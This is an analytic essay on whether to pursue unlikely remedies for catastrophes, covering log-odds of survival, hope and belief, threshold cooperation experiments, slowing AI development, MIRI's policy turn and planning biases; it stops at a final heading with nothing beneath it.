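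Yudkowsky imagines someone with a clever scheme for saving the world who dismisses every objection on the grounds that, if the objection is correct, everyone will die anyway. One of his replies is that, in practice, people who assume one objection is false rarely stop there. They assume that each new unwelcome fact is false too, and they usually don't keep count. If each assumption independently has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 9% for two assumptions and 0.24% for five. Yudkowsky thinks that even if the argument could justify betting everything on an improbable assumption, it could do so only once.

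The total falls more slowly if the assumptions tend to be true together. If the first has a 30% chance and each of the next four has a 70% chance given those before it, the total is about 7%. It also matters whether every possible way of preventing the catastrophe requires all five. If so, 0.24% is an upper limit on the chance of success, and planners can do nothing about it. But if one scheme requires all five and another requires just two of them, the second scheme's conditions are 37 times as likely to hold. So the objection is a good reason to count assumptions and to prefer plans that need fewer, but it does not rule out every plan that needs several.

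Yudkowsky's most fundamental objection is that these planners count on the particular miracle their scheme needs, when he thinks some other unexpected good news is much more likely. If humanity survives, he expects it to be because people faced their real situation and were ready to use such news. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some remedy exists, and that it is equally likely to be any one of ten. Someone who assumes that prevention is possible is planning for the whole 20%, while someone who assumes that their own remedy works is planning for only 2%. It may therefore be better to build skills and resources that would help with several remedies than to commit entirely to one.

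He is also very sceptical of first impressions. In an untested field such as AI alignment, he would cut an apparent certainty of success to perhaps 50%, and an apparent 40% chance to almost nothing. Lowering such estimates makes sense, but he offers no data to justify cuts this steep. The arithmetic above gives better support to his warning about harm. He thinks desperate schemes usually do damage, partly because their inventors dismiss objections and partly because they take resources from more realistic work. He also rejects deceiving the public to keep it calm, because the public would have no reason to trust the deceivers if a real opportunity appeared.

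The post came out on 1 April, and readers disagreed about how much of it was serious. According to a clarification that Yudkowsky endorsed, the only jokes were the title and the final answer, which half-pretends that the rest is an April Fools' prank. The pessimism was real, but references to a "0%" chance of survival were not literal. In a survey a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied gave estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI ranging from 66% to 98%.

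### Playing to one's outs

Ladish accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but rejects the mindset. "Dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and Ladish finds the phrase demotivating. The alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind does better to work out which cards could still win the game, known as "outs", and play to win if one turns up. Trying to limit the damage instead almost always leads to defeat.

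Ladish does not mean this to be a different strategy, and agrees with Yudkowsky that people should face the true odds. Ladish also warns against betting on one unlikely scheme or using desperation to excuse violent plans. Someone who knows of no outs should look for some, such as new approaches to alignment or policies that would allow more time. Ladish still defends working on one necessary part of a plan when the other parts seem unlikely to be ready in time, because any successful plan will probably need several things to go right.

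The argument for assuming success fits the card game unusually well because a narrow defeat is worth no more than a heavy one. The player therefore loses nothing by risking a heavy defeat for a 5% chance of winning. But for a society, a smaller disaster is better than a larger one, so limiting the damage may be the best use of its resources.

Commenters on the post also pointed out that a *Magic* player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways a real catastrophe might be avoided. A drastic plan that relies on one out can destroy others that the planner has not noticed. One of these may be that the situation is less serious than it looks, in which case a cautious plan would have been better. Another commenter expected that 100 people who each played to their own outs would often undermine each other's plans.

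Ladish replied that too few people were trying to devise good plans, and that Yudkowsky's constant criticism discouraged them. But one commenter pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan that inspired many sensible people and a few reckless ones could do more harm than good. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern, but added that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. Ladish was also much more confident that the slogan was personally helpful than that it would suit everyone.

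### Log-odds as a measure of progress

Yudkowsky defines "dignity" as humanity's log-odds of survival. The odds are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the odds always adds one unit, called a bit, but how much this raises the probability of survival depends on the starting point.

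| Probability of survival at the start | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Measuring progress in log-odds is meant to help people who believe that the chance of survival is tiny. If they think in probabilities, even a very good project seems to achieve nothing. But ten projects that each doubled the odds would together raise the probability of survival from 0.01% to 9.3%. The first would add 0.01 percentage points and the tenth 4.4, although the total would be the same in any order. Log-odds give all ten equal credit. That is fair if all ten are going to happen, but a project that happens without the other nine adds only 0.01 percentage points.

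When the starting point is known and each project leads to a known result, ranking projects by log-odds gives the same order as ranking them by probability, because one always rises with the other. The rankings can differ when the starting point is uncertain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the probability of survival is 0.01% and a 20% chance that it is 50%. Project A would double the odds of survival, but only in the first case. Project B would raise the probability to 60%, but only in the second.

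| Project | Average gain in log-odds | Average gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 bits | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 points |
| B | 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.12 bits | 0.2 × 10 = 2 points |

Average log-odds favour A by a factor of nearly seven, while average probability favours B by a factor of 250. B raises the overall chance of survival from about 10% to 12%, while A leaves it almost unchanged, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose B. The two measures conflict because the log-odds are averaged across the two cases. Calculating the overall probability first and then converting it to log-odds would also favour B.

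This example supports part of the argument for assuming that the goal can be reached. The hopeful case has only a 20% chance of being true, but effort makes almost all of its difference there. B would be the better project as long as the hopeful case had more than about a 0.1% chance, so even the 0.24% that remains after five convenient assumptions would be enough. A planner who estimates that chance honestly can therefore sometimes justify concentrating on an unlikely case, provided that the work does no harm in the likely one.

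A reader of Yudkowsky's post raised a related objection. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, which makes it 0.55% overall. That is better than a known chance of 0.5%, but averaging the two log-odds gives the equivalent of only about 0.32%. Someone who maximised average log-odds might therefore refuse a free test that would reveal which figure was right, because taking it would seem to lower the log-odds of survival by 0.8 bits. The test itself would not change anyone's chance of survival, and the result might help people choose a better plan.

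Yudkowsky replied that people should aim for probability in the long run and use log-odds only as a short-term guide. He compared this to a gambler who refuses a bet with a 51% chance of doubling all their money and a 49% chance of losing everything, because they expect to make more bets later. The guide is useful only if people expect more chances to improve the odds, don't expect a single opportunity that would greatly raise the probability, and can continue until the gains start to diminish. Project B is the kind of opportunity that the second condition excludes. Yudkowsky's own choices fit his reply, since he says he worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, where each bit of log-odds adds most to the probability.

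### The climber's leap

Unlike in the cases so far, believing that a goal can be reached can affect whether people reach it. In two essays in his collection *The Will to Believe* (1897), the philosopher William James describes a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. If the climber trusts himself, his confidence will steady his feet, but if he doubts, he will hesitate until he is exhausted and trembling, and then fall. James concludes that the climber should believe what he wants to be true, because the belief helps make it true.

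James limits this advice to facts that depend partly on the believer, and excludes such things as the movements of the stars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) sets out the further conditions from his title essay. The evidence must not settle the question, the person must be able to take the belief seriously, the matter must be important, and putting off the choice must amount to making it.

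Confidence can raise s, the chance that a feasible leap succeeds, but it does not raise f if the gap is wider than anyone can jump. Similarly, engineers' confidence might help them finish a curtain in front of Thwaites Glacier, but it would not make the glacier respond to colder water.

The case also depends on the climber having no other way to escape. Suppose full confidence would give him a 70% chance of landing safely, but he would have an 80% chance of rescue if he waited. If he convinced himself that he could not miss, he would jump and lower his chance of survival. He should therefore use the evidence to decide whether to jump before he tries to become confident.

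The mathematician William Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, a view now called evidentialism. His example is a shipowner who suppresses his doubts about an old ship, sincerely comes to believe that it is safe and sends it to sea with passengers. Clifford thinks the owner would be just as guilty if the ship arrived safely. A government that persuades itself that a risky remedy will work is more like the shipowner than the climber, because it risks other people's lives and its confidence may stop it from checking for faults.

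One reply on James's behalf is that if confidence helps people succeed, a person's knowledge of their own confidence is evidence that they will succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this might remove the conflict with Clifford. But it can remove only part of the conflict. Suppose the climber's chance of success is 20% plus half his confidence. If he is 40% confident, his chance is 40%, so his belief is accurate. If he is 100% confident, his chance rises to 70%, but he is then 30 percentage points more confident than the evidence supports.

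### Resolve without belief

A less risky solution is to commit to the goal without believing that one will reach it, though whether this is possible is controversial. Marušić's *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012) describes the problem people face when they decide to do something they know is difficult. If they believe they will do it, they are going against the evidence, but if they think they will probably fail, their decision does not seem serious.

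According to Rioux's *Hope*, Marušić's solution applies to goals that are "up to us", meaning that people will fail only if they stop trying. Someone who decides to quit smoking, for example, can settle what will happen by deciding what to do. Their reasons for quitting can then justify the belief that they will succeed, even if their record suggests otherwise.

This reasoning does not extend to a remedy that may be impossible, even if it works for smokers. If no curtain can stabilise the glacier, the builders will fail however long they keep trying, so their decision to build one cannot determine whether it will work. Even on Marušić's view, they are not justified in believing, against the evidence, that they will succeed.

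Rioux thinks that serious decisions don't require this belief. Her example is Betsy, who has often failed to become athletic but decides to run a marathon. Betsy believes neither that she will run it nor that she will fail. She tries different training plans, runs with a partner and hires an expensive coach. If she entered a bicycle race on the same day, or refused to train, we could criticise her for being inconsistent. This criticism would make no sense if she merely wished to run a marathon, so she seems to have really decided to run it.

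According to Rioux, hope keeps Betsy going. Betsy wants to succeed, sees success as possible but uncertain, and focuses on that possibility without raising her estimate of how likely it is. This helps her look for new methods instead of dwelling on earlier failures.

Marušić objects that people who decide to do something without believing they will succeed will sometimes plan for success and sometimes for failure, and may lose either way. Rioux answers that they can make a main plan and a conditional one. Betsy can save a little for next year's race in case she misses this one, as long as she can still afford her coach. A government can likewise commit to a full remedy and still prepare sea walls, as long as it keeps enough money for the remedy. It can also honestly announce that it has decided to try, without predicting success.

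Believing in success can even make a plan worse. Rioux gives the example of someone trying to give up coffee. If they are sure they will succeed, they may see little reason to get rid of their espresso machine or take a longer route to avoid the café. Someone who only hopes to succeed has more reason to take these precautions, because they admit they might fail. Likewise, engineers who are unsure a remedy will work have more reason to test it and look for ways it could backfire.

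Hope may not be enough for James's climber, who might need certainty to steady his legs. If so, he would have a practical reason to want a belief that the evidence doesn't support. But he has to act within moments and has no use for a second plan once he has jumped. A programme that lasts for decades needs accurate estimates throughout, because the people running it have to keep deciding what to test, how much to spend and when to stop.

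## Goals that depend on other people's cooperation

Confidence can help James's climber because it steadies his own legs. When a remedy needs several governments or companies to act at once, expectations also matter because each decides partly by guessing what the others will do. They may then fail to reach a goal they all want and can afford, only because they all expect it to fail.

### How expecting failure can cause it

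Suppose a flood has a 50% chance of happening and would cost each of two neighbouring countries 100 units. A barrier would prevent it, but only if each country contributes 10 units. If just one contributes, it loses its money and the barrier isn't built. The table gives the average result for one country.

| | The other contributes | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −10 | −60 |
| Refuse | −50 | −50 |

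If both countries contribute, neither can do better by changing its decision alone, and the same is true if both refuse. Game theorists call each outcome an equilibrium. The engineering, budgets and danger are the same in both equilibria, which differ only in what each country expects the other to do.

Let p be one country's estimate of the chance that the other will contribute. Contributing is worth −10p − 60(1 − p) on average and refusing is worth −50, so the country does better on average by contributing when p is above 20%.

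Forecasting cooperation is awkward because the forecast can affect the result. If a trusted adviser announces that each country has a 50% chance of contributing, both have a reason to contribute, and the forecast turns out to be too low. If the adviser announces 10%, both have a reason to refuse, and the forecast looks justified. Planners still have to predict whether people will cooperate even when refusing would be wrong, but a correct forecast of failure is weak evidence that failure was unavoidable.

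Trust has limits, of course. If each share cost 60 units, refusing would be better whatever the other country did.

Cooperation also gets harder as the number of countries grows. If ten countries face the same choice and all ten must contribute, contributing is worthwhile for each only if there is at least a 20% chance that the other nine all will. If their decisions are independent, each of the nine must be about 84% likely to contribute. Requiring only eight contributions gives limited help, because one country's money then matters only if exactly seven of the other nine contribute. Contributing is then worthwhile only if each of the others is between about 64% and 89% likely to do so. Below that range the effort will probably fail anyway, and above it the others will probably succeed without the extra contribution.

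A conditional promise works better. If each of the two countries promises to pay only if the other does, the −60 in the table becomes −50, and promising is worthwhile for any p above zero. Many treaties use such a condition, taking effect only once enough countries have ratified them.

Early action can also change the costs. Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, point out that policies promoting solar and wind power have made both much cheaper, so one country's efforts make it easier for others to follow. They conclude that cutting emissions is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Their argument is persuasive for solar panels, which get cheaper as people buy more of them, but less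 so for a one-off project such as the curtain at Thwaites.

### How likely the disaster has to be

Economists and psychologists have tested these ideas by paying people to play threshold games. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave €40 to each member of a group of six. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

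A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. Suppose the group is bound to fail without that share, and let r be the probability of losing everything after a failure. Giving half of one's money is then better than giving nothing if the chance that the others will supply the rest is above

(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 90%, contributing is worthwhile on average if a player sees at least an 11% chance that the others will do their part. At 50%, it only breaks even when the others are certain to contribute, and at 10% it loses money on average whatever they do. Failure is therefore unsurprising at the two lower risks, but even at 90% only about half of the groups reached the target.

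That figure varies between experiments. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90% game with members of the public at a fair in Barcelona, and every group succeeded. The Barcelona players gave more than their fair share in the early rounds, whereas Milinski's groups fell behind and had to catch up. Early generosity may have reassured other players, but the two experiments also differed in their participants and in the good cause that received the money. Groups whose players started with unequal sums also succeeded, though the poorest players gave about 71% of their money and the richest about 47%.

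*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) reports on a similar game, played once a day for 28 days by 286 people who joined a new group of six every day. Each player had 100 points, and the group needed 300. Groups reached the target 75% of the time when the risk was 90%, and 48% of the time when it was 60%. By the formula above, contributing is worthwhile at 90% risk if a player thinks there is at least an 11% chance that the others will contribute enough, but at 60% risk that chance must be at least 67%.

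The experiment also tested the effect of expectations directly. On some days, players stated how many points they would give in each of four situations, knowing that their answer for the situation matching their real group could count.

| Most others give at least 50 | Most others think people should give at least 50 | Average contribution | Total for six such players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 33.9 | 203 |
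| Yes | No | 43.6 | 261 |
| No | Yes | 48.7 | 292 |
| Yes | Yes | 51.7 | 310 |

Six average players would reach 300 only in the last row. With the same money and the same danger, whether the same people succeeded would therefore depend, on average, on how much they expected others to give. However, about a quarter of the participants gave less when they expected others to give more, as the calculation with eight out of ten countries would suggest.

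In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 293 new people in June 2020. They had predicted that a real threat, the Covid-19 pandemic, would make people more cooperative, but contributions and success rates stayed about the same. The pattern therefore seems stable for this design and population.

### Why an unknown threshold is worse than an unknown loss

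In all of these games, the players knew exactly how much would be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) made that amount uncertain in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a further sum. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

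In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips and the loss was €15. In other versions, the size of the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make groups worse at avoiding it. When the threshold was known, 18 of the 20 groups avoided the loss. When it was unknown, all 20 suffered the loss, and only four had bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding it.

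When the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the tenth can buy 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. Buying only 14 would waste the money spent on them, so the tenth player has no incentive to fall short. Uncertainty about the loss doesn't change the calculation, because the average loss is still €15.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional expensive chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets a €0.05 return, while the chip is worth €2 to the whole group. The players are therefore back in a prisoner's dilemma, and their behavior was consistent with one. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average group proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

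Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then asked how much uncertainty it takes to destroy cooperation in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. If the range of possible thresholds is W chips wide, an extra chip lowers the risk by 1/W, which is worth €15/W to the buyer. The chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so the buyer gains only if W is below about 15.8.

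| Possible thresholds | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None | 18% |

Cooperation broke down almost exactly where the model predicted. The three middle rows are new evidence, but the first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they may describe the same groups, and it would be safer not to count those groups twice.

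The threshold in the game plays the same role as the difficulty D in Cotton-Barratt's model, so these results apply to any remedy of unknown difficulty. If people cannot estimate D even to within a factor of ten, the range is far too wide for self-interest to sustain cooperation. In the earlier calculation with 10,000 contributors, joining was worthwhile because each contributor saved 20 lives on average. A contributor who cared only about their own survival would consider just the 1 in 500,000 reduction in their own risk of dying, and might reasonably decide not to join.

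A later experiment suggests that the effect is real but less absolute. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds, which let them see whether the others were keeping their word. The threshold was either $120 or a random amount between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

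| Information about the threshold | Average group contribution | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

Part of the difference between this 42% and the near-certain failure in the earlier experiments comes from the design. When the threshold may be as low as zero, every dollar reduces the risk, and contributing $101 out of a possible $240 automatically gives a 42% chance of success. In the earlier game, the first 100 chips did not reduce the risk at all. The clearer sign of resilience is that contributions fell by only 15%, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's groups cut theirs by half.

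The precise warning raised contributions, but the improvement from 42% to 61% could be due to chance because each condition had only ten groups. Even with this warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe, although it would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120. Better science can help people cooperate, but it has to be very precise, and a threshold may be easiest to locate once it is too close to avoid.

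Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of waiting for better information. They take as their example the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. In their game with thresholds from 100 to 200, a fine of just over €0.80 for each missing chip would make buying worthwhile for everyone. But someone has to agree to the fine and enforce it.

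### Slowing AI and the standard of ambition

People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether slowing it down is a goal of this kind. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects that many of them dismissed the idea without examining it. They had spent some fifteen years on the extremely ambitious project of designing a superintelligence that would be safe for everyone. When that proved too hard, they rejected slowing AI as unrealistic because it would require many people to coordinate.

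Her main argument is that people have been inconsistent, because they met enormous obstacles in technical alignment with enormous efforts but stopped discussing slowing AI after a single obstacle. She does not claim to know that slowing AI would work, but she tentatively guesses that some attempts would be worthwhile. She counts many things as slowing, from moving money towards safer research to halting one category of work until developers can show it is safe.

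A technical project and a coordination project should face the same questions about feasibility, the chance of success and cost. The answers may differ, because one brilliant team can sometimes solve a technical problem, while a coordination problem may need the agreement of people who have never heard of it.

Grace also disputes the idea that valuable technologies are unstoppable. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Recombinant DNA researchers organised a moratorium on their own experiments and then adopted guidelines that prohibited some of them. Many countries have avoided human cloning and the genetic modification of babies without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of embryos. Her other examples include nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering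 and recreational drugs.

Some useful technologies develop slowly even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

The examples refute the claim that nobody ever holds back a valuable technology, but they are less useful for estimating the chance of success with AI. A close precedent would combine very large and immediate profits, strong military interest, experts who disagree about the danger, and a need to act quickly in several countries. None of the examples clearly has all four. The list also includes only technologies that people did restrain, so it cannot show how often attempts at restraint fail.

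Whether people can hold back a technology is also a separate question from whether they should. The slogan "you can't stop progress" confuses the two, because "progress" usually means that things are getting better, and a machine that killed everyone would not make things better. With the strep A ban, regulators were able to delay the vaccine but may well have been wrong to do so. Holding back a technology also doesn't have to mean stopping it permanently. If money and favourable laws can speed a technology up, less money and stricter laws can slow it down.

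### When a race is worth entering

The most common objection is that if one country or company slows down, a less careful rival will build powerful AI first. Grace answers with a simple game. Two players each own 10 units and can build a powerful AI at a cost of 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes everything the other has. So far this is an ordinary arms race, in which building is always the better choice.

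She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. Building alone is now worth −1 on average. If both build, each gets −6, and a player who holds back while the other builds gets −10. There are again two equilibria, because each player wants to do whatever the other does. Holding back is the better choice only if the probability that the rival will also hold back is more than 80%.

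That result depends on how bad extinction is. In Grace's game it costs 10 units, no more than losing to the rival, and she notes that her numbers are made up. If x is the chance that building destroys everything and L is the loss when it does, holding back pays when the probability that the rival will hold back is above

(9 − 10x) / (xL)

| Chance that building destroys everything | Trust needed if L = 10 | Trust needed if L = 100 |
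|---|---|---|
| 5% | Holding back never pays | Holding back never pays |
| 10% | Holding back never pays | 80% |
| 30% | Holding back never pays | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 8% |
| 70% | 29% | 3% |
| 90% | Holding back always pays | Holding back always pays |

Grace is right that the existence of a rival does not by itself make racing sensible. As evidence that people are open to persuasion, she cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. But the table also shows that at 5%, a purely self-interested player would race even if extinction were ten times as bad as losing. Holding back makes sense only if the danger is greater than that or the players care more about extinction.

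Disagreement about the danger makes matters worse. Suppose L is 100, and one company puts the danger at 5% while another puts it at 50%. The first will build whatever the second does. Knowing this, the second does better to build too, because holding back would leave it with the same risk of destruction and no share of the prize. So one optimist can draw a pessimist into the race, unless the pessimist thinks disaster is at least 90% likely. The game exaggerates this pressure by assuming that a second builder adds no danger, when a race would probably leave both companies with less time for safety.

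In Grace's more detailed model, players divide their effort between safety and speed, and each benefits from some of the other's safety research. In one of her examples, an unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival is racing as fast as it can. A player still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because half of that work also protects the rival's AI, and this is worth more than the lost chance of winning. The result depends on the rival using the research, but it shows that players can have options besides racing and giving up.

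### Chips and short delays

Another objection is that computing power accumulates during a pause, so progress would catch up afterwards. In Gan's model of the division of computing power, a lab's computing power doubles every six months and the pace of research rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. At full speed, the lab reaches the endpoint in 18 months. If it stops capability research for the first 12 months but keeps adding chips, it resumes at twice the original pace and finishes after about 23 months. The year's pause delays the endpoint by only five months, and the lab passes through the whole dangerous range in 11 months instead of 18.

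This objection is serious for a pause on research alone. If chips stopped accumulating too, the delay would be the full 12 months. The objection would also matter less if safety researchers used the pause well, or if growth in chips came mainly from profits that a pause would reduce. A plan to slow AI therefore has to cover what happens to the hardware.

Even a successful effort to restrain the leading developers might delay the danger by only a couple of years. Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Grace replies that a year is valuable because safety research continues, governments change and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did in February 2020. A first delay might also lead to enough support for a second.

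Grace has the stronger argument if safety work is making progress. Bostrom's model showed that how long a delay is worth having depends on the rate of that progress, and a year in which nobody learns anything useful only postpones the danger. The rules could also slow safety research as much as capability research, or restrain the careful companies and miss the careless ones. Grace thinks even clumsy regulation would slow AI, because obstructing something requires less understanding than building it. That is probably true, but the clumsiness would also make it hard to spare safety work.

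### MIRI's change of strategy

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, eventually put more of its effort into slowing AI. It began in 2000, aiming to build a superintelligence as fast as possible because it assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003 it turned to alignment, and in 2017 it started a large technical research programme, which its leaders judged in 2020 to have "largely failed".

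In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI explains that it adopted three objectives in 2023: policy, communications and research. Policy and communications would probably take priority. The policy objective is an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand it much better. If governments are not ready for that, MIRI wants them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later.

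MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. It had become more optimistic about policy because, after the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than it had expected. It still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but wrote that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed."

Choosing between plans by their relative chances is the right method when every chance is small, and it avoids the double standard that Grace criticised. But the change did not remove the hard problem, because someone would still have to use the time gained by a halt to make AI safe. MIRI recognises this, and some of its leaders hope people will first find ways to enhance human intelligence and then return to alignment. Policy is then one step in a longer plan, and its value depends on how likely the later steps are to work.

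The chance of success also depends on who makes the attempt. In a note to the update, one MIRI staff member disagreed with the decision, arguing that research was what the institute did best and that regulators lacked technical arguments more than public ones. This is a good objection because an organisation can be right that policy is the more promising field and still be better suited to contributing to it through research. For the threshold game, the most interesting part of the plan is the off switch. A government that is unwilling to stop now might agree to prepare, and visible preparations would add credibility to its promise to stop if others did.

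### Pacing proposals and antitrust law

By late 2026, the debate had moved from whether to slow AI to how companies might pace it. Gan describes two of the proposals. The AI Futures Project proposes setting minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research, limiting which models a lab may use for its own research, and capping monthly risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers should use the time gained by slower development for safety research.

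Companies that agree to limit how fast they develop AI may break antitrust law, even if their purpose is safety. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers.

A company can do some safety work, such as testing its own models, without an agreement, and it would hold back alone if it thought disaster nearly certain. An agreement matters most to companies in the middle of the table above, which would hold back if they could trust their rivals to do the same. A conditional agreement gives them that trust, so legal doubt about such agreements most affects the companies that are most open to persuasion.

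The experiments suggest that legal permission to talk would not be enough. Non-binding pledges worked well when everyone knew the threshold and badly when nobody did, and no company knows how capable AI would have to be for people to lose control of it. Developers would also need a way to check one another. Gan notes that outsiders can detect large amounts of computing power, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. A limit on large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than a promise to do more safety work.

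A government could avoid much of the antitrust problem by imposing the same limit on every company, since the companies would not have to agree with each other. The government would then face the same kind of choice as the companies, because its willingness to set a strict limit may depend on what it expects other governments to do.

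## How judgements of difficulty bias choices

Anyone deciding whether to attempt a remedy first has to judge how hard it would be. People may misjudge the difficulty, which distorts f, s and c. Believing that a remedy is hard or hopeless may also change how seriously they take the danger and how much effort they make, even when it shouldn't. Psychologists have studied both problems, but mostly with students and online volunteers, and some of their findings apply to decisions about catastrophes much better than others.

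### Optimism about one's own plans

The best-documented error is the planning fallacy, in which people are confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would hand in their final-year theses. Four had not finished when the study ended. The other 33 had predicted an average of 34 days and took an average of 56. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and about half missed even that date.

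In a second study, 104 students predicted when they would finish schoolwork and household jobs. They were 74% sure of finishing the schoolwork on time, but only 37% did. In a third study, 78 students thought aloud while they made a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, 7% were about past experience and only 3% were about what might go wrong. Most could remember being late before, but they tended to blame temporary causes or ones specific to that occasion. *Backward planning* notes that researchers have since found the same optimism in many kinds of personal, academic and professional work.

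Still, students who expected to take longer on their theses generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A planner who compares several remedies may therefore rank them correctly even if every estimate is too low.

The theses took 64% longer than predicted. An overrun of that size could ruin a construction project with a fixed budget, but it matters much less when nobody knows a problem's difficulty to within a factor of ten. In the log-uniform model, with difficulties from 1 to 10,000, raising the whole range by 64% lowers the chance of success with 100 units from 50% to about 45%. The planning fallacy is therefore a good reason to distrust a cost estimate for the Thwaites curtain, but it has little bearing on whether a curtain could work. The students' optimism is also weak evidence about goals that may be impossible, because they were all doing things that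 people regularly finish.

### Overrating oneself and others on hard tasks

People make a more complicated error when they judge their own performance on hard tasks. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen person who had already taken it.

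| Quiz | Average score | Average error about own score | Average error about own lead over the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, participants thought they had scored about twice as much as they had, but still thought the other person had done better.

Moore and Healy explain both errors without assuming vanity or modesty. Before they saw a quiz, participants expected to get about 5.4 questions right. When the quiz turned out to be hard, they lowered that estimate, but only part of the way, because they weren't sure how they had done. They knew even less about how the other person had done, so they lowered their estimate of that person's score less. On average, they estimated 1.5 for themselves and about 2.9 for the other person. Some of the first error may have a simpler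 cause, since a score of 0.71 leaves hardly any room to guess too low.

If the same thing happens with difficult remedies, a research team could overrate its own chance of success and still leave the work to others who seem better placed. If every team did this, nobody would start. Moore and Healy mention an experiment in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon. The explanation requires only that people know their own performance better than other people's, so it could apply to research programmes even though they are very different from trivia quizzes. A laboratory knows its own failed attempts better than its rivals'.

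The participants were also too sure of their estimates. Ranges that they considered about 90% likely to contain a score contained it only 73% of the time, and 55% of the time when they gave the range before seeing the quiz. For a problem of unknown difficulty, this may be the most damaging error. Suppose the evidence shows only that D lies somewhere from 1 to 10,000, but an overconfident planner puts it between 10 and 1,000. The planner will think that spending 10 units cannot succeed, when it has a 25% chance. After spending 1,000 units without success, the planner will conclude that the goal is impossible, although a feasible goal had a 25% chance of needing more than that.

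### Smallpox, malaria and the choice of examples

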